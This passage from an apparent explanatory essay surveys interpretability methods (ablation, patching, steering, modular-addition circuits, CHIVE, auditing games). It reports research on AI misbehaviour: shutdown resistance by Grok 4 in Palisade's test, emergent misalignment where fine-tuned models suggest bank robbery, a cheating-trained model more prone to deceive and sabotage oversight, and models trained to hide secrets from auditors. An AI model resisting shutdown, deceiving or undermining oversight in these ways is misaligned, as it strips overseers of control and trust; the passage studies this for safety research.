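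Those limits hold only for the tested prompt. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance could return in a suitably modified environment, and Thorstad points out that Palisade studied one task in which resistance did no significant harm. Changing Myanmar to Sweden had almost no effect until other parts of the prompt changed too, so a factor that testers have ruled out may matter in another prompt. For this reason, Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that developers need evidence that a disposition stays stable when circumstances and incentives change, as well as outputs that an evaluator approves of.

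Experiments can also make a behaviour seem more common than it is. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions the criticism that researchers find alarming behaviour by deliberately searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear. Palisade's 97% is a rate for one model, one task and one set of instructions. To estimate how often Grok 4 would resist shutdown in ordinary use, researchers would need a sample of the tasks and instructions its users give it.

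## Experiments that open the network

Someone who has a model's weights can change its computation while keeping the prompt fixed. For example, a tester can run the planet conversation twice, interfere with one part of the network during the second run, and compare the probabilities of "Saturn". Because the input is the same, any difference must come from the interference. Changing the prompts for Gemini and Kimi K2.5 revealed which words mattered, and this kind of experiment can reveal which parts of the network those words act through.

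### Removing, copying and adding

To remove a component (ablation), the tester first runs the conversation normally and notes the probability of "Saturn", say 0.55. She then runs it again with the component's output replaced by zeros. If the probability falls to 0.10, the component helped produce the switch. However, the later layers may never have received zeros from that component during training, and may malfunction when they do. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output over many texts, which removes only what was specific to this conversation.

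Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, using two inputs that differ in some respect. The tester runs the version in which the user mentions reading on the train and stores the activations. She then runs the version with the objection, replacing the activations at one place in the network with the stored ones. Suppose "Jupiter" scores 4 points more than "Saturn" after the remark about the train, but 1 point less after the objection. If patching raises the difference from −1 to 1.5, it restores half of the 5 points lost after the objection.

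That figure depends on the tester's choices. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that patching can give different results with a different comparison input or measure of success. The remark about the train, for instance, neither expresses the user's doubt nor mentions the answer, so the copy may undo the effect of the doubt or of mentioning the answer.

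The third method, steering, adds a direction to the activations. The activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, h, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is then a direction v in that space. The tester replaces h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a case in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then named the bridge when a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

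Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate whether these directions are features the model uses or partly products of the method.

Ablation removes a component to test whether the network needs it for some behaviour, while steering strengthens a pattern of activity to test whether that is enough to produce the behaviour. A positive result in one test doesn't guarantee a positive result in the other. For example, a network may need a component for a behaviour even though strengthening that component's activity doesn't produce it.

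### Adding on a circle

The best-understood example involves modular addition, or clock arithmetic. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 makes 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer network of the type used for language models on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned to get nearly all the others right as well. This regularity has hardly any exceptions, but it does not explain how the network adds pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

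Nanda and colleagues found that the network works as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For the number a it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and for b it stores cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
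3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, but a single frequency would separate it poorly from some wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores across frequencies therefore separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong ones.

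Ablations support this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, the usual measure of error in training, by 70%. The account also implies that the last step uses only ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

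They also used the account to study training. The network soon memorised its training examples, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training examples. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, removing them raised this loss more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the circle method. With the frequencies left in, the loss hardly changed during that period, either on the training examples or on the other sums.

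This is a clear case of an internal measurement revealing a change before behaviour did. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to remove only because they had already studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the accuracy would jump.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock. When they fixed a network's attention to weight both numbers equally, they found a different method, which they called the Pizza.

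An ordinary clock face illustrates the Pizza. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on a single line through the centre of the clock. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 2 o'clock lie on another line through the centre. A network can therefore average the positions of two numbers and find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

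The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although these pairs have different sums. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the fixed-attention network to one of its circles. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the restricted network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The restricted network was right on only 32.8% of sums, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

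The two kinds of network are a trained counterpart to the two circuits for exclusive-or, except that their outputs differ in a way an observer could detect. The networks can hardly be told apart by their answers, but anyone who saw the scores could notice that one network's confidence depended on the distance between the numbers. This is visible without looking inside the network, though it would be hard to interpret without some idea of the network's method.

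In 2025 two papers challenged the claim that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both are versions of what they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both conditions.

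This procedure doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. But each frequency can still narrow down the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle. At frequency 14 in the first network, the right answer and an answer that is off by 8 are neighbours, whereas at frequency 35 they are almost opposite. Only the right answer remains a good candidate at every frequency. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with many moduli agreed with this. For a modulus of 66, which does have smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies for which the exact theorem works.

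Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the units by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They drew their conclusion after training hundreds more networks.

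The disc is good evidence that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But their scores still differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the score for the right answer doesn't depend on the distance between the numbers, the published Pizza network got 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. The abstract account explains why both networks add correctly, but not why one of them fails at certain distances when restricted to a single circle.

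### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Commercial language models learn arithmetic among many other things, and nobody can analyse them as completely as these small networks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of the computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described its activations in terms of features, worked out which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and checked the result by altering some of the features.

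For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, while the other works out its last digit exactly from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together, these results determine the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. This method works, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the model's explanation is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, because the intermediate steps it describes are not the ones the model used.

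The mismatch needn't involve any attempt to deceive. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by getting sums right in training, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method. Kimi K2.5's stated reasons for mentioning the surveillance also matched its behaviour poorly, but the researchers found this by comparing those reasons with experiments on prompts. For addition, ordinary correct answers can't show that the explanation is wrong.

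Wrong answers might show whether a model adds by carrying or by using two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. Forgetting to carry would make the answer ten too low, but a low estimate could do the same. Sums such as 31 + 48 involve no carrying, so if a model often missed those by exactly ten, the two paths would be the better explanation. This test would need a model that makes enough mistakes, and someone would first have to think of the two paths, which is much easier after looking inside the model.

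### From insecure code to malicious advice

Researchers studying emergent misalignment first found a surprising regularity, then looked for its mechanism. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

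These comparisons changed only the training data, and they ruled out some explanations without anyone looking inside a model. For example, exposure to insecure code can't be enough to cause malicious advice, since the educational version contained insecure code too. But the comparisons don't explain why insecure code should lead to malicious advice about something else.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect is much more general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 questions. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Versions without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when they rewarded it for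 wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

To find the mechanism, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activity increased most, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment. They called the strongest the toxic persona feature, because the texts that activate it most are usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

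Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters when it first learns to predict text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model does too. Some of the models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

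Later work supports the basic idea but points to a more complicated mechanism. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that steering with a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Steering also returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

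OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also makes some features less active, and that reactivating certain ones can realign a model. Many of these had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when weakened, so the mechanism isn't a single switch. In another study, OpenAI researchers chose features differently and again found many that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, including ones they labelled "hacker" and "satan".

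The word "misaligned" also covers several dispositions. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the features interact, and suggest that finding out may require studying circuits.

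Their account still adds to the regularity by offering a reason for the link between insecure code and robbing banks, and by giving engineers a feature to adjust in a trained model. Engineers can also repair such a model without knowing about the feature. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

### Measuring a trait before the answer

Researchers can measure the toxic persona feature separately from the malicious advice it is meant to explain, and the two don't always agree. If researchers inferred the persona only from the advice, saying that a model gave the advice because it has a toxic persona would be circular, like explaining opium's effects by its dormitive virtue.

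Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

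The feature is therefore more than another name for a high score on that test. In the cheating model, it even indicated a problem that the test had missed, which comes close to what Meehl demanded of reinforcers. The answers did become harmful as the proportion of bad data increased, so the feature's rise without misaligned answers is not good evidence that it is a bad indicator of misalignment.

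All these measurements compare whole models. To explain a particular answer, researchers should measure the trait before the model begins to write, because a feature for toxic speech might otherwise be responding to toxic words the model has just produced. Anthropic's persona vectors are suitable for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure starts from a description of a trait in words and collects activations for two groups of responses, which differ in whether they show the trait. The vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

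v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without the trait)

Researchers can then measure how far the activations point in this direction, or steer the model along it. For the planet exchange, they could build a sycophancy vector from questions about books and films, then measure the activations along it at the end of the user's objection.

If a high reading regularly preceded a change of answer in new conversations, the reading would support the trait explanation without relying on the answer being explained, so the evidence wouldn't be circular. The trait would also be more than a label for that answer, because the researchers would have defined it using other material.

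However, a reading that predicts changes in the model's answers doesn't show that the trait causes them. The reading might be high only because the prompt contains an objection, in which case it adds no information beyond that. Testers should check whether it still predicts changes among conversations with the same objection, and whether lowering it by steering makes the model keep more of its correct answers. They would also have to check that steering doesn't just make the model ignore everything users say.

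The weights and the prompt determine the activations at the end of the prompt, so a reading of those activations is the same every time anyone reruns the planet exchange. Even a perfect reading could therefore help explain only the probability of "Saturn", not the outcome of a particular run.

### Networks that compensate

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance because other components may compensate for its removal. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024), who found that later parts of a language model can partly compensate for removed attention heads, and that the amount of compensation varies with the input. Suppose a tester removes a head and the probability of "Saturn" falls by only two percentage points. The head may contribute very little to the switch, or it may normally produce most of it, with a later component compensating when the head is removed.

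Woodward's definition of a direct cause requires the other variables to stay fixed. Following this definition, the tester can remove the head while holding the later components at the values they had in the normal run, so that they can't compensate. This measures the head's direct contribution, but it doesn't predict what would happen if an engineer deleted the head and let the rest of the model adjust.

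A large effect can also be misleading. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that normally receive signals from the region. Removing a component from a neural network may likewise do damage by giving later layers values unlike those they normally receive, whatever the component itself normally does.

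Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms:

- Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis that could be wrong.
- Distinguish information that is present in the network from information that it uses.
- Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
- Find out how the components depend on each other.
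- Check which parts of the account remain true in other conditions and other models, and revise the first choice if necessary.

Findings about a network's internals depend partly on how researchers measure them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had looked in such networks for the frequencies that explain addition and found nearly all of them at once, which suggested a much messier method. The paper attributes the mess to their choice of mathematical tool.

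With a prime modulus, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying them amounts to adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, or 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and they found that the network was multiplying by much the same method that other networks use to add.

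By these principles, the explanation of how small networks do modular addition is strong. Researchers know what the parts do, how they fit together, and what happens when they are removed. The evidence on the toxic persona feature is less complete. Steering shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour, and similar features in other models suggest that the result isn't specific to GPT-4o. But what the feature does to later layers, and how it depends on the features that become less active, are much less clear.

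An experiment on mice shows why studying one component at a time may not be enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, an area on each side of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side could evidently restore the other's activity, which silencing only one side would not have shown. Researchers may have to remove several components of a neural network together for the same reason.

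### From one model to another

A mechanism found in one model may be absent from another that behaves the same way. Calling mechanisms in two models "the same" can also mean several things, and they may match in some respects but not others. Their components might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar patterns in the weights.

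Researchers have trained Pythia models from different random starting weights, in sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Attention heads that attend to the previous token develop on a very consistent schedule, and they generally appear earlier and strengthen faster in the larger models. Their positions are less consistent, so someone who had found such a head in one model could reasonably expect to find one in another, but shouldn't expect it to be in the same place.

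Other results also suggest that abstract descriptions carry over better than detailed ones. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. They also report that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features, while the set of directions those features cover together remains much the same. This is a reason for caution about any one feature, including the toxic persona feature.

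*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar mechanism for modular addition in a very different kind of network, an image-generating model that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. The model represents the pictures with periodic features and combines these features using the same trigonometric identities.

Addition has a compact mathematical structure that any successful network can exploit, but giving way to users may have no such structure. The mechanisms Chen and colleagues found in three open models are therefore only a hypothesis about a commercial model that changes its answer after a similar objection. Researchers could repeat the patching experiments if they had access to that model's weights, and even without access they could test a prediction. In the open models, naming a wrong answer and merely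 expressing doubt acted through largely different components, so further training against one kind of pushback might leave the effect of the other largely unchanged. That result in the commercial model would give the hypothesis some support, although a different mechanism might also produce it.

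## Direct tests of internal tools against reading the transcript

Researchers can measure how much internal tools help an investigator only if they can check the investigator's answers. The true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so in some recent tests the investigator instead has to say whether a particular change to the input would change the behaviour, which researchers can measure.

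### Explanations that help someone predict

These tests judge an explanation of a behaviour by how well it helps people predict what the model will do when the input changes. This standard grew out of simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs from explanations of it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) traces simulatability to work by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, among others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines counterfactual simulatability, in which a person reads a model's input, output and explanation, then infers what the model would do with other inputs. The explanation should be general enough for the reader to draw inferences about new inputs, and precise enough for those inferences to be right.

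Suppose the model in the planet exchange produces the explanation that it changes its answer whenever a user doubts it. This explanation is general because it also covers questions about rivers and mountains. If the model then keeps its answer about the longest river when a user doubts it, the explanation is imprecise.

A predictor may be able to guess the model's behaviour without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement.

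Like Woodward's account of explanation, this standard doesn't require anyone to mention a network's internals.

### How CHIVE finds its questions

The largest test of this kind is by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments on it. It works in four steps:

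1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways (usually 10 to 15 for the test data). The model under study answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
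4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations drop out.

Each investigation provides up to four claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of this behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15 points, and leave out claims in between. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the main model under study, they started with 4,714 prompts and obtained 4,433 claims. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't recur, and balanced true and false claims, which left 1,294.

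### A function with misleading names

In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. With `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, often after working through each step of the arithmetic correctly.

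The investigating agent tried these edits, among others:

| Change to the prompt | Approximate rate of the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
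| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest a range, and that this suggestion overrides the arithmetic. This fits the renaming results very well. The agent was less careful about the request to find bugs. The request halved the rate of the mistake, but the agent treated this result as refuting the idea that Gemma had avoided pointing out a bug to seem helpful.

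Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they take the test's right answers only from the measured effects of the edits. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` lowered the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The request to find bugs lowered it by 44 points, which is too much for a claim to count as false and too little for it to count as true.

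### What the predictors could read

A predictor, in most runs Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript (the prompt and one of the model's answers) and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question in ordinary English.
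- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English. It has two parts, one that writes the description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are most active at a chosen token, with a short label for each.

The predictors could read activations but not change them, and they could not rerun the model. If they could rerun it with an edited prompt, they could run the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing so.

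The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for Gemma, with three different models as predictors:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
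| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript. For Opus 4.8 the differences were negligible, but Gemini did much worse with two of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens per call, and had another model improve the instructions for each tool overnight, but the tools still didn't help. They got the same result with a second model under study, Qwen3-8B, and without the filters on the claims.

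Predictions from the transcript alone might have been too accurate for the tools to improve. Karvonen and colleagues checked this when they repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on. No tool raised the score, even on claims where the transcript-only predictor was unsure.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions for 479 true claims and found the causal connection stated for only three (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

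Individual readings did sometimes help. According to the blog post *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), about the paper of the same name, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" in the `randomNum` case, which helped the predictor see that the names were the cause. In another case, a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from finished software) had produced code with an odd expression, which Gemma mistook for a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The transcript-only predictor expected this mistake to depend on the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation but not decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, and the predictor correctly changed its forecast.

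Other readings were misleading. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. As a result, the predictor wrongly forecast that Gemma would still look up "xqc" after the default setting was changed.

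A reader commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post, asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or mostly missed the right one. The paper's figures suggest they mostly missed it. When the NLA changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer, the new answer was "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. A predictor that searches many descriptions without finding a cause may reasonably conclude that the edit won't matter.

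There may also be a more basic problem, because a network's response to another prompt depends on its weights. Two networks could have the same activations on one prompt but respond differently to an edited version, so a predictor who sees only activations has to guess how the rest of the network would respond. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that causal claims may require access to weights or circuits, but they think it is also possible that activations contain the information and current tools fail to extract it.

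### Generating ideas and testing them

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the tools contribute in this role. They took four case studies in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. Both Claude models named this cause first in all ten attempts. Across the four cases, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

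This weakens the case for the tools, but there are only four examples. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes, which may have influenced which details they chose. Another case, in which a model plans a rhyme before writing the line, had been public since 2025. The newer Claude model named that cause first in seven of ten attempts, against two of ten for the older one, so it may have reproduced the finding from its training data.

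CHIVE's authors describe it as a stand-in for the questions that interest them most. Anyone with access to the model could find the right answers by running the edits, and most of the behaviours are fairly simple. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without an experiment. One co-author wrote on the forum that CHIVE is a fair test but not the strongest case for internal tools. He expects them to be most useful when experiments on inputs are hard to design. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it suspects it is being tested, without writing this down, and a convincing version of the situation may be very hard to build.

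That is a good reason not to dismiss the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in the harder cases, where nobody can check their readings. The post accepts this and says that causal claims based on such tools, including those in developers' reports on new models, are only suggestive evidence.

### Games with planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because similar ones had succeeded in auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour or piece of knowledge, and auditors try to discover it.

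Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the third knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret. Sparse autoencoders consistently helped it, as did the logit lens, which shows what word a network would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. But the most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it, which doesn't involve the internals.

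Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger game, *AuditBench*. They trained models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russian interests in discussions of policy. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, along with one of two kinds of training against confessing. One model for every combination made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

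With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which needed no access to the internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. On average, the five internal tools helped with only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. For that group, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the two groups with stronger training against confessing, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

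Karvonen and colleagues cite this study among those in which such tools clearly helped, which overstates its results. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, though they did help in particular cases. For example, they raised the number of investigations that detected a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8, but writing the start of the model's replies, with another model supplying the prompts, raised it to 15.

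The tools may have done better in some of the games because a planted secret often shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If "gold" is active although nobody has mentioned gold, an auditor has a good clue to the secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt among other possible causes, and the difficulty is finding out which one matters.

The games also test whether an auditor can find a behaviour rather than explain it. An auditor wins *AuditBench* by naming a behavioural regularity, such as "defers to users even when they're wrong", so a tool can help an auditor win without explaining why the model has that tendency. In the planet exchange, the equivalent would be discovering that the model gives way to objections, which is the tendency that prompted the request for an explanation.

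### Better descriptions of activations

Later work has mostly examined NLAs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, even if it misdescribes what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports their argument. The true description of an activation scored better on reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. However, it scored better than fluent versions of itself with one or more false claims added only 56% to 64% of the time, little better than chance.

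Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to improve the method with an NLA that reads several layers and earlier parts of the text, and a short final stage of training that penalises false claims. It did better than the original on most of their tests, but not on one that resembles CHIVE. In that test, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen gave a wrong answer, a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Longer training didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

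On one task, Qwen could identify the native language of an essay's author, or the period in which a book was written, more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the text. Qwen's activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text. How much a tool adds therefore depends on how well the person or model using it can read a transcript.

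Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, then asked whether its verdict on a moral dilemma would change if the user's stated opinion were removed. Before training, its answer was always yes. Afterwards, its answer was yes in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion changed the verdict and in 9% of the others. But on claims from new CHIVE investigations, a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. Qwen therefore seems to have learned how it tends to behave, rather than how to use information from its own activations.

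### Reading, intervening and explaining

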